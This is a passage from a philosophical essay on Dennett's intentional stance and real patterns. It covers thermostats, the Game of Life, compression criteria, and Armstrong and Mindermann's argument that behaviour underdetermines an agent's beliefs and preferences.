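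"True Believers" makes the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and "voluminously" is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". According to Dennett, all there is to believing that the bus will come is being such a system, with that belief included in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. Belief remains objective on this account, although observers can discern it only by using the strategy and confirm it only by the strategy's success.

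These claims fit together because people choose whether to adopt the stance but not whether it succeeds. A child who pretends that a doll is hungry can just as well pretend that it is full. Someone predicting the commuter has no such freedom, because if he wrongly attributes to her the belief that the bus is cancelled, he will look for her in the wrong place. Dennett makes a similar point with astrology, which is also a strategy for predicting people. As far as anyone knows, it works on nobody, but if it worked on some people, that would be a surprising fact about them that we would want to explain.

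Dennett treats one kind of usefulness, success in prediction, as enough to make an ascription of belief true. Earlier writers had claimed less. The philosopher W. V. Quine regarded talk of beliefs as an "essentially dramatic" idiom, in which a speaker imagines herself in another person's state of mind and says what she would say in it. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett describes an emerging consensus along these lines, that such talk is indispensable in practice although, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs. McCarthy's 1979 conditions were more generous to machines, but he distinguished whether an ascription is legitimate from whether it is useful, and the case for ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, his example, was much stronger on legitimacy than on usefulness.

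Dennett did not always keep to this view. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critical paper first published in 1981, Stich (2011) collects passages in which Dennett calls beliefs "idealized fictions" or places them midway between concrete things and abstractions. The thesis of "True Believers" is clearer than these remarks and is the one worth testing.

### Lecterns, thermostats and Martians

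Dennett finds people using the strategy almost everywhere. They say that clams stay shut until convinced that the danger has passed, and that apple trees vary in how cautious they are about concluding that it is spring. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best. Dennett declines to sort these cases in advance into real believers and things merely treated as believers, so he needs another way to stop the thesis from applying to everything.

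Dennett's test case is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Someone could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett does not count it as a believer because the strategy adds no predictive power. People already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit. They could equally have said that it is afraid of moving. The commuter is different because the rules determine what she believes before anyone sees what she does.

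The thermostat does slightly better, because someone who doesn't understand the switch can learn something from "it believes that the room is too cold". But Dennett doubts that this belief is really about rooms or cold. The same mechanism could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state represents only that something is too low. He then imagines giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without being reorganised, and eventually it would be perverse to say that its beliefs were about anything except heat in that room.

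Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat becomes a system that really represents the world. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objects to going that far. He argues that his own condition, that mental terms must unify otherwise disparate behaviour, would save Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". Dennett includes thermostats deliberately, because he thinks the same principles apply to interpreting a thermostat and a person. But he adds that the difference in degree is enormous, so understanding how a thermostat works inside reveals very little about how people do.

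However, the reason for excluding the lectern is problematic because it depends on what observers already know, and an engineer already knows what a thermostat will do. Dennett considers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by calculating the movement of every particle on Wall Street, without attributing a belief to anyone. If usefulness to the observer determines what counts as a believer, people are believers for one another but not for the Martians, a result Dennett calls intolerable.

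Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have dialled with another finger or used different words, with the same effect on the market. These physically different events are all orders for 500 shares. Dennett later called such a regularity a *real pattern*.

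He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian, who overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house. A Martian with no concept of belief would think the human had performed magic.

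The reply is only partly successful. Martians who can calculate what the broker will do can presumably also calculate what would have happened if he had used another finger, so they miss no predictions. They lack only a reason to group the cases together, and a critic may doubt that they have failed to discover anything if they never need that grouping. But the example does show that the physical description of the broker and the description of him as wanting the shares can both be accurate. Dennett adds that the Martians could not avoid the intentional stance entirely, because a Martian who enters a contest with a human already treats the human as someone who wants to win, and beings who theorise and communicate must take the stance towards themselves.

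Physicists are in roughly the Martians' position toward a magnetic "snake" they have built. Beim Graben describes how tiny nickel spheres, floating on water in an alternating magnetic field, assemble themselves into the snake. Once a plastic bead becomes its head, the snake swims around, picks up loose spheres, grows and speeds up. A journalist wrote that it "acts hungry", although known laws of mechanics, electromagnetism and fluid flow explain everything it does. Beim Graben rightly concludes that observers who know all the physics can still use the intentional stance. But the snake swims erratically, so "it is hungry" predicts little except that it will pick up the spheres it meets, which falls far short of voluminous prediction. The case suggests that something can look like an agent without being predictable as one, and only the predictability matters to Dennett.

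### Stich on irrational people

People are much easier to predict from the intentional stance than nickel spheres are, but they are not ideally rational. Stich argues that this is devastating for Dennett. If an intentional system by definition believes and wants what it ought to, it makes no sense to say that one has reasoned badly, yet people say this about each other all the time. Suppose an astronaut sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have got the arithmetic wrong, or he may have forgotten to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations make sense, and so does saying that a man wants a chocolate bar although he knows it will give him a week of painful hives.

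Stich finds two answers in Dennett's work, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, talk of beliefs fails when the agent isn't rational, and the predictor has to fall back on the design stance. Dennett says that when a prediction fails, people look for missing information or unusual goals before they question the agent's rationality. Stich replies with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. People would first assume that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

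Dennett sometimes supports the hard line by arguing that natural selection would have produced creatures with mostly true beliefs. But selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive and reproduce, and these can be false. In Stich's example, an animal with plenty of other food falls ill after eating something and from then on treats all similar foods as poisonous. It is wrong about most of them, but it avoids the dangerous one.

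On the soft line, predictors start from ideal rationality and correct it with what they have learned about human failings. Dennett accepted that people do this but insisted that the corrections are "laid over" a framework of rational norms. He was wary of building a permitted level of error into the theory, and compared this to a chess rule that counts a game as legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. The comparison does less damage to that idea than he thought, because when two beginners overlook an illegal move, a spectator can still see that they are playing chess and usually predict what they will try next.

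Stich thinks the ideal of perfect rationality is unnecessary, because people measure others against themselves. He imagines a safety engineer called Oscar, whose data logically implied that an explosion was likely. Oscar has an excellent excuse for missing this, because the implication depended on a theorem that nobody proved until six months after the accident. His colleague Otto had only to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. If Otto claims that he saw the light and remembered the instruction, but that it never occurred to him to do anything, nobody will accept this as an excuse. An ideally rational agent would have made neither mistake. People readily accept that Oscar made his because they can imagine making it themselves. They can't imagine making Otto's, so they look for some hidden explanation.

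In "True Believers", Dennett replies that nobody is perfectly rational, and that the objective fact is that the strategy works as well as it does. When someone deceives himself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes. That is plausible for self-deception but not for the astronaut, who certainly got his sums wrong. For the astronaut, Dennett does better to rely on his own definition, which refers to the *most predictive* interpretation rather than the most flattering one, and the most predictive interpretation may well include an error. The thesis therefore survives only if Dennett takes the soft line and lets psychologists find out how rational people are. Stich (1985) defends their right to do so against philosophers who argue that no experiment could show people to be irrational.

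Another of Stich's objections is harder to answer. Dennett conceded that we might stop attributing beliefs to some "people" if we discovered that they were organic puppets controlled by Martians. Stich points out that the puppets would be just as predictable as before. If the discovery matters, there must be more to being a believer than predictability. Dennett could say that the real believer is the puppet together with its operator, since the operator produces the pattern of behaviour. But he would then be using the causes of the behaviour to decide who has the beliefs, and his definition of a believer does not mention causes.

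### Does attribution require rationality?

Stich replaces the assumption that an agent is ideally rational with the assumption that it is similar to the interpreter. Fodor and Lepore deny that people need to assume any kind of rationality. They attribute to Dennett the principles that an agent's beliefs are necessarily mostly true and mostly coherent, that it believes whatever follows from them, and that it mostly wants what is good for it. Dennett argues that without some such assumption, nobody could rule out that the agent will do something "utterly stupid", so attributing beliefs to it would yield no predictions.

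Fodor and Lepore answer that prediction requires only that people be reliable. Some chess players always fall for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Opponents can exploit this without knowing what is wrong with the players' planning. Everyone can predict that the moon will look larger to their friends when it is near the horizon, although psychologists are unsure whether the illusion involves any reasoning. A customer who knows that the newsboy intends to bring tomorrow's paper can predict that he will, without considering his motives, because people usually do what they intend. Even where prediction relies on people drawing conclusions, the predictions would still be useful if people drew them 87 percent of the time.

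The appeal to evolution doesn't help Dennett either. If natural selection gave people mostly true beliefs, that is a fact about their history that could have been otherwise, so it can't show that beliefs *must* be mostly true. Dennett might say that a system of mostly false states would not deserve to be called a belief system. In reply, Fodor and Lepore propose "shmeliefs", which are exactly like beliefs except that their definition doesn't require most of them to be true. Perhaps people have shmeliefs, which would still be about the world and still explain what people do.

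Dennett's account of false belief gives a partial answer. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that the stool is a yard away. The Greek philosopher Democritus may have been wrong about all of physics, but he had countless true beliefs about where he lived and what makes a good pair of sandals. Likewise, the chess player's opponent can call his move a blunder only because she assumes he wants to win and knows how a knight moves. If he were trying to lose, the same move would be a good one. So the rule that he falls for forks seems to depend on many sensible beliefs and desires she has already attributed to him.

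Fodor and Lepore expect an appeal to this kind of background and say that it still needs an argument. The chess example partly provides one, but only for a claim about how interpreters *find out* what someone thinks. A realist can agree that interpreters have to start by assuming that people mostly make sense, and add that the beliefs were there before any interpreter arrived. To draw a conclusion about what a belief is, Dennett needs his thesis that there is nothing more to belief than the success of the strategy, and the assumption of rationality cannot establish that thesis by itself.

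### Dennett and Levin compared

In *Cognition all the way down*, a 2020 essay for the magazine Aeon, Levin and Dennett argue that biologists have taken a commendable caution too far. Biologists accept that brains process information and guide purposeful behaviour, but insist that a cell is not really "figuring out" where it is. Levin and Dennett compare this to how behaviourism kept psychologists from seeing behaviour as the effect of hopes and beliefs. They want biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones".

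According to the blog post *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), Dennett and Levin are careful not to claim that such simple systems are conscious. They hold that a system can have goals without understanding them, and they measure its intelligence partly by how far its concerns extend in space and time. They also make Dennett's argument from prediction, that the laws of physics are a good guide to what an electron will do but not to what a mouse will do. Their version of Levin's argument from control is that bioengineers who try to micromanage cells like "dumb bricks" are playing "with our hands tied behind our backs", a remark quoted in *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020).

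The joint essay plays down the differences between its authors. In a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2020), it describes a "profound difference" between mechanisms that engineers design and those that natural selection assembles. Levin's later essay gives that difference much less weight.

**Prediction and control.** Predicting a system and controlling it often go together. Dennett himself notes that people build better traps by considering what an animal knows and wants. But a description that predicts a chess computer's moves may not show how to control it. From the intentional stance, the computer is a sophisticated agent that knows where the pieces are and wants to win. Someone who wants it to play badly, however, can't use rewards or arguments and should turn down the difficulty setting, which puts the computer next to the thermostat on Levin's scale. An opponent who only wants it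 to move its queen can give it a reason to do so by attacking the queen. The computer's place on the scale therefore depends on whether the user wants to change its aim or its next move, while Dennett's classification is the same in both cases.

Dennett recognises three stances, but only success with the intentional stance makes something a believer. Levin gives none of his protocols this special status. This difference affects what each of them can say about truth. Both sometimes hold that there is no fact about a mind beyond the success of some method. Levin concludes that mental terms propose ways of interacting with a system and do not say what it is. Dennett concludes in "True Believers" that attributions of belief are true, because the method's success is an objective fact about the system. Dennett is closer to realism here, and his argument is better, because the householder who turned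 the dial could not choose whether turning it worked.

Dennett's strategy begins by assuming that the system is rational. Levin needs that assumption only when the way to interact with the system is to argue with it, since an animal or a gene network can be trained without having reasons for anything. A dog with thoroughly irrational habits, for example, may still be easy to train. The objections from Stich and from Fodor and Lepore therefore do little damage to Levin's view.

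The drawback is that Levin's account is less specific than Dennett's about what a system thinks. Dennett's rules imply that the commuter believes the 8.10 is coming, and explain why she believes that rather than something else. Successful training shows that a system has learned, but it may not show what the system has learned about. The conditioning experiments by Biswas and colleagues do not settle whether a gene network expects "food", mistakes the "bell" for it, or has no beliefs about either.

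## Whether a useful attribution is also true

Suppose someone predicts from the commuter's beliefs and desires that she will be at the stop just before 8.10, and she is. At least three accounts could explain why the prediction came true. Her belief about the bus may be a convenient fiction that gives the right answer. Talk of the belief may describe a real regularity in how she behaves. Or the belief may be a particular state inside her that causes her to leave the house. Dennett defends the second account, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the third.

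In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that nobody could find by cutting an object open. When he had made this comparison before, one critic replied that such points are only useful fictions, and another that they are obviously real. Dennett thinks it matters less whether abstract objects exist in general than whether a particular one is useful. His "lost sock center" is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It is as exact as a centre of gravity but has no use, whereas centres of gravity help physicists represent real forces. He needs an equally clear way to tell a good pattern from a useless one, and he begins with patterns of dots.

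### Six frames of dots

Dennett's six frames, A to F, each have ten rows of 90 dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black squares with white gaps between them. The program also added random noise. In frame D the squares are almost perfect. Frames A and C both have 25 percent noise, but it affects different dots in each. Frame F has so much noise that nobody can see any squares.

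Dennett decides whether a frame really has the pattern by considering how many bits it takes to send someone an exact copy. The sender can always use the bitmap, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. If she can instead send the rule for the squares, followed by the exceptions, in fewer than 900 bits, the pattern is real. The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when no description of it is much shorter than the series itself.

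If 25 percent noise means that 225 of the 900 dots in frame A have the wrong colour, listing these exceptions one by one takes 2,250 bits, because it takes 10 bits to pick out one dot from 900. If the rule for the squares takes another 50 bits and the number of exceptions takes 10, the total is 2,310 bits, which is far longer than the bitmap.

But a list of this kind is wasteful, because it also records an order for the exceptions, and the order doesn't matter. The sender and receiver can instead agree on a numbering of every possible set of 225 dots, and the sender can transmit the number of the right set. There are about 2⁷²⁵ such sets, so the number takes 725 bits and the total is 785. Frame A therefore has the pattern, with 115 bits to spare. The same assumptions give these totals for other amounts of noise:

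| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits if the sender lists each one | Bits if she sends the number of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1 percent) | 150 | 130 |
| 90 (10 percent) | 960 | 478 |
| 225 (25 percent) | 2,310 | 785 |
| 300 (33 percent) | 3,060 | 881 |
| 450 (50 percent) | 4,560 | 955 |

When half the dots are wrong, even the better method takes more bits than the bitmap, so the pattern of squares is gone. When a third are wrong, it saves only 19 bits. That saving would disappear in a language that needed 70 bits for the rule instead of 50. The choice of language can therefore decide borderline cases, although it matters less as the data grows. Ordinary image files show the same gradual loss. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces six increasingly noisy images of a checkerboard, each 65 kilobytes. The cleanest compresses to 1 kilobyte, the next four to 19, 30, 46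 and 58, and the noisiest does not compress.

On this criterion, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". One of the noisier frames, written out in hexadecimal digits, would probably look random to readers, but the squares would still make it compressible. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, unintentionally provides another example. He looks for the best description of the string 0110111001101110, using a simplified score that adds one bit per error to the length of the rule. Repeating "01" eight times scores 12 (2 bits for the rule and 10 errors). Repeating "01101111" twice scores 10, and copying out the string scores 16, so he prefers the second. But the string is exactly "01101110" repeated twice, which scores 8, so a shorter description existed even though it was not among his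 three candidates.

People choose how much error to tolerate. Someone who wants an exact copy of frame A needs every exception to the rule. Someone who only wants to bet on the colours of further dots can use the plain rule and expect to lose one bet in four. Dennett points out that scientists accept such trade-offs all the time, for example when engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's because the calculations are easier. Two people can even profit by betting on different patterns in the same data, but neither can choose which patterns will be profitable to bet on.

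### Gliders

The dots in the frames never change, so Dennett turns next to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. Time advances in ticks, and a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. Otherwise it will be off.

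If three cells in a horizontal line are on and all the cells around them are off, the middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they come on. The horizontal line becomes a vertical one, and at the next tick it changes back.

A glider is a five-cell shape that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four ticks. Knowing this, anyone can predict that it will be 100 cells further along after 400 ticks, provided that nothing gets in its way. Making the same prediction by applying the rule to every cell on a 200 by 200 grid would take 16 million steps. Enthusiasts also describe "eaters", which can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair themselves. Although no single cell ever moves, people who describe the grid in terms of gliders and eaters can say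 that things travel, collide and survive. Their predictions are only usually right, because stray debris can break a glider.

Observers of the Game of Life know its only law and can see every cell, so they don't use the word "glider" to stand in for a mechanism they have yet to discover. They are like the Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street, but they would still be foolish to ignore gliders.

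It also reveals a gap in the criterion. The starting position and the rule together determine everything that happens afterwards, so a complete and very short description of a game need not mention gliders. Knowing about gliders mainly saves calculation, and Dennett relies on this saving in his most dramatic case, a chess-playing computer that could in principle be built out of gliders and eaters. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen 3 kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. An observer who knew how to read the configuration as a chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one. Otherwise she would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. To cover this case, a criterion has to count the calculation required as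 well as the length of the description. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross later proposed one based on "logical depth", roughly the time a computer needs to unpack a short description.

### Why Dennett declines the label

Dennett thinks that beliefs are real in the way that gliders in Conway's Game of Life are. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but nobody could do it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles. An instrumentalist can accept this and still say that "he believes the brick will hit him" is a tool that need not describe anything. Dennett replies that such a tool works because it describes something real. Sailors off Maine do better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart accurately represents the coast.

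Dennett also denies that beliefs are idle by-products of what the brain does. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's colour or typeface makes less difference than changing what passers-by take it to mean. He counts a factor that people can vary and test in this way as a cause, even if no strict law connects signs with crowds.

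He calls his position "mild realism", but at the end of the paper he leaves others to decide whether it is realism or instrumentalism, because he finds the view clearer than either label. He has good reason to refuse "instrumentalism", but his reluctance about "realism" is harder to understand, because whether a shorter description exists does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Observers only choose which of the available patterns to use.

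### Fodor's argument from success

Fodor wanted more than a pattern in behaviour. As Dennett presents his view, beliefs are real only if the order that people notice in one another's behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as an order among structures in the brain. The argument has four steps:

1. People predict one another well by attributing beliefs and desires.
2. The best explanation of this success is that people have inner states with the contents that others attribute to them, and that these states cause behaviour in ways that fit those contents.
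3. The fact that something best explains a success is good reason to accept it.
4. So people probably have such inner states.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. Even Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs, admires how well people predict behaviour with it. For the second step, Fodor proposed that the inner states are sentences in a "language of thought". On this view, the commuter has one sentence in her brain that means the bus leaves at 8.10 and another that means she is to keep her job, and together they make her leave the house. Predictions sometimes fail because slips and distractions come between this process and what she does. The program that produced the six frames worked the same way, applying a perfect rule for the squares and then adding noise.

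Dennett answers with a second set of frames, which he made by almost the opposite process. He scattered black dots around five evenly spaced lines, densely near each line and thinly further away, so that they formed blurred bands. Then he repeatedly picked three dots at random in a vertical strip and gave all three the colour of the majority. The edges of the bands sharpened until the frame looked like a noisy version of the squares, although the process contained no rule for drawing squares. A person's behaviour could likewise fit neat sentences about her beliefs even if nothing in her brain had the form of a sentence. Dennett suspects that language supplies much of the neatness, because a speaker has to choose one word or another. Evolution can also produce order without any representation of it, as when birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles that no bird represents.

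The reply defeats the second step if that step depends on a general rule that neat patterns come from equally neat mechanisms. Thermostats are a simpler counterexample. One thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms, and another may contain a chip that stores a number, yet "it believes the room is too cold" is equally useful for both.

But nothing in the example suggests that a pattern can exist without any inner counterpart. The five bands had one, even though their sharp edges did not, because Dennett scattered the dots around five evenly spaced lines. Both thermostats also contain something that changes with the temperature. A realist can therefore give up the idea that beliefs are sentences in the head and still insist that something in the commuter would be different if she believed that the bus left at 8.20. Dennett need not disagree, since he describes talk of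 beliefs as a way of indirectly measuring dispositions spread through the brain and body.

The remaining dispute is over whether the inner facts divide up as the words do, with a separate state for each belief, and evidence could help settle it. Even the two sets of frames differ on close inspection. In the first, the edges nearly always fall exactly at every tenth dot, while in the second they are more often a dot or so out of place. Dennett concludes that Fodor's view goes further than the evidence supports, but does not claim to have refuted it.

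### Does every pattern count?

Another objection is that patterns are too easy to find. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that no criterion can separate real patterns from bogus ones, because any set of data equals any pattern one likes plus a remainder. Oceanographers divide sea-height data in several such ways. Mean sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because gravity is uneven, and 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, for reasons that include tides and currents. One study may treat as noise the variation that another sets out to explain. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are.

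The point about subtraction does not undermine the compression criterion, because the remainder also takes bits to describe. About half the dots in a pattern picked at random will differ from those in frame A, so describing the frame as that pattern plus a list of the differences takes more bits than copying it out. Nearly all patterns fail the criterion for this reason.

McAllister has a better argument about noise. Suppose a cause in the world produces one pattern in the data, and nothing produces a second pattern. An experimenter could rearrange the other influences so that the second pattern compresses the data better than the first, even though the cause of the first is still operating. He is right, and frame F is nearly such a case, because the program still contained the rule for the squares. Compression is therefore a poor test for separate causes. But Dennett wanted a test for order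 in the data, and he is willing to say that frame F has no squares, since he thinks an "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction.

McAllister also rejects prediction as a test. He says that a pattern that does worse on new data just has more noise than people thought, and that any limit on noise is arbitrary. But chance is not an arbitrary limit. Betting on the squares in frame A wins three times in four, compared with about half the time for a random pattern. He also infers that every component of the data must have its own cause, which does not follow. A reading of 20 degrees can be split into 12 and 8 even if nothing caused the 12.

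Still, the criterion admits too much. Suppose a rule describes a perfectly printed frame but puts every square one dot too far to the right. The rule gets 90 dots wrong, so the description takes 478 bits, which is still short enough for the misplaced squares to count as a real pattern. The criterion also lets us attribute to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there, because doing so takes far fewer bits than recording its position every second for a year.

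The obvious remedy is to compare a description with its rivals as well as with the bitmap. "It stays where it is" is shorter than an account of the lectern's belief and desire and predicts just as much, so the belief and desire are superfluous. This also gives Dennett a better reason to exclude the lectern than the one he gave in "True Believers", because it does not depend on what observers already know. Ladyman and Ross add a similar requirement, but McAllister objects that theirs would leave only one real pattern in each set of data. That would be absurd for the sea. We could avoid the problem by requiring only that a description save something that its rivals do not. Descriptions based on the earth's rotation and on its uneven gravity would then both pass, since each explains differences in the sea's height that the other does not.

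### Millhouse's repair

The lectern's immobility is a real pattern even though the lectern has no beliefs, so a description can succeed without everything in it being true. It is therefore hard to say how much realism about beliefs the compression criterion supports. Millhouse (2022) makes this complaint in *Really Real Patterns* and proposes a different criterion. For example, one calculator might add numbers digit by digit and carry, while another looks up each answer in a stored table. Both give the same answers, so a compressed description of those answers fits them equally well and can't show which one carries.

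Millhouse asks how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. One can think of an interpretation as a program that takes the system's physical states and returns the corresponding model states. If a short program can do this faithfully, the system has the pattern to a high degree. According to Geometry Matters, the program tends to be short when the physical states that correspond to the same model state resemble one another and differ from the rest.

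A thermostat with a metal strip does well on this test. A program can read the angle of the strip, compare it with two limits and return one of McCarthy's three beliefs (too cold, too hot or OK). Suppose the program takes 100 bits. It will work for as long as the thermostat does.

Someone could also attribute the same three beliefs to a brick by pairing the brick's exact state at each moment with whatever the thermostat believed at that moment. But she would have to list every pairing. Specifying one of three beliefs takes about 1.6 bits, so a list for 1,000 moments needs about 1,600 bits, plus whatever it takes to identify the brick's states. She also couldn't use the list to predict the belief at the next moment.

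The test also applies to brain research. The Santa Fe Institute describes an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and found a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective. They did it to warn neuroscientists, who must interpret many measurements to map brain activity. Millhouse holds that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

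Millhouse's criterion supports a stronger realism than Dennett's, because it requires states of the system to correspond to states of the model. In this he accepts some of what Fodor claimed and Dennett denied. The commuter's brain may realise her belief about the bus in many ways that have little physically in common. If so, the program that interprets her brain could be very long even though the belief predicts her behaviour perfectly, and the thermostat would have its beliefs to a higher degree than she has hers. Millhouse could reply that a person has far more beliefs, so the interpretation has more to cover, or that the interpretation should start from her dispositions instead of her neurons. Both replies are reasonable, but the second makes his criterion more like Dennett's.

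### What success requires

The view that beliefs are convenient fictions now looks less attractive. A fiction can predict well. Physicists sometimes treat the earth and the moon as two points, which works because the forces on all their parts add up to nearly the same total as they would if the two bodies really were points. That fact remains even if we call the points fictitious. In an interview for the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse also resists the conclusion that scientific models are all just useful fictions, and argues that information theory can help explain how we can learn about reality from imperfect models.

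The regularity that makes an attribution useful may not be in the thing being described. Viewers successfully attribute anger to Donald Duck because the animators drew him to behave as an angry person would. The regularity is in the film, where the animators put it. If a viewer asked what Donald would do in a scene that nobody had drawn, nothing about the drawing itself would make one answer correct. But a thermostat will respond to a cold night that its designers never considered.

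This is a problem for the no-further-fact reading of the protocol view, which holds that a cell's memory is nothing more than the success of protocols. If training a cell succeeds reliably because of a regularity in the cell, then "the cell remembers" is a claim about the cell. A protocol theorist can instead claim that there is no fact about the cell's memory beyond that regularity. Dennett holds a similar view about belief, and neither Fodor's argument nor Millhouse's criterion refutes it.

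But the regularity is distinct from the success. A protocol can succeed once by luck, without any regularity, and a regularity can exist where nobody has tried a protocol. The gene networks that Biswas and colleagues simulated would have been just as trainable if nobody had thought of pairing the stimuli.

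## How many minds fit the same behaviour

A real regularity in a system's behaviour can fit more than one account of what the system believes and wants. If we know two of the three things involved, a belief, a desire and an action, we can often work out the third. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog near unattended food. An observer who assumes the dog wants the food can infer what it believes from how it moves. If she doesn't know what it wants either, many combinations of belief and desire fit the same movements.

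Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These desires are opposites, but each would lead her to call when combined with the belief described.

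Philosophers call the general problem the *indeterminacy of interpretation*. In Quine's version, a linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". Quine argued that she could make either translation fit everything the speakers are disposed to say by adjusting the rest of the dictionary. He concluded that there is no fact about which dictionary is correct, which is a stronger claim than saying that nobody can find out.

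Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs. An interpreter has to work out what a speaker believes and what her words mean together, because each depends on the other. To get started, Davidson's interpreter follows the principle of charity and assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. Davidson thought the remaining choices were harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

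### Three thermostats

The thermostat has no words to translate, but it raises the same problem. Here are three accounts of it:

- **The competent thermostat** wants the room at 20 degrees and always chooses the best action.
- **The bungling thermostat** wants to avoid 20 degrees and always chooses the worst action.
- **The indifferent thermostat** wants nothing and follows a rule.

To compare them, give each action a score for how much the thermostat wants to take it.

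| Room | Competent (picks the highest score) | Bungling (picks the lowest score) | Indifferent (ignores scores) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or colder | Heat on: 1, others: 0 | Heat on: −1, others: 0 | Rule: heat on | Heat on |
| Between 19 and 21 | No change: 1, others: 0 | No change: −1, others: 0 | Rule: no change | No change |
| 21 degrees or warmer | Heat off: 1, others: 0 | Heat off: −1, others: 0 | Rule: heat off | Heat off |

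Watching for longer doesn't help us distinguish the three thermostats. If someone opens a window, all three turn the heat on. If the householder turns the dial to 17, the competent thermostat now wants 17, the bungling one wants to avoid it, and the indifferent one has a new number in its rule. Levin's persuadability test therefore puts all three at the same point on his scale.

Most people will find the idea of a bungling thermostat absurd, because its perverse desire and perverse choices would have to cancel out exactly. That may be a good reason to reject the idea, but it isn't based on the thermostat's observed behaviour.

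### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every agent has this problem. They describe an agent with two components. A *reward function*, R, gives a number for how much the agent wants to take each action in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a *policy*, π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation:

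p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so she would learn nothing from further observation.

The observer can make progress by assuming a particular planner. But if she assumes that people always choose what is best for them given the facts, she has to conclude that the commuter wanted to stand in the rain waiting for a cancelled bus. Many researchers assume instead that people choose well apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann object that human errors are often systematic.

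The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help, because a helper who has no idea which reward function is right has no safe choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that every choice the helper could make falls short of the best one, under some reward function, by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why the simplest account need not be the sensible one

When several theories fit the same behaviour, the usual approach is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

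Take a person whose policy needs a program of a million bits, and say that 50 bits are enough for any of the small conversions below (both figures are invented). Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy, and this is one of the small conversions. So no account of her can be shorter than 999,950 bits, or it would provide a shorter program for the policy. But three silly accounts are almost as short as that, since each consists of the policy plus one small conversion:

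- She wants nothing and just follows the policy.
- She wants to do exactly what the policy dictates, and she always succeeds.
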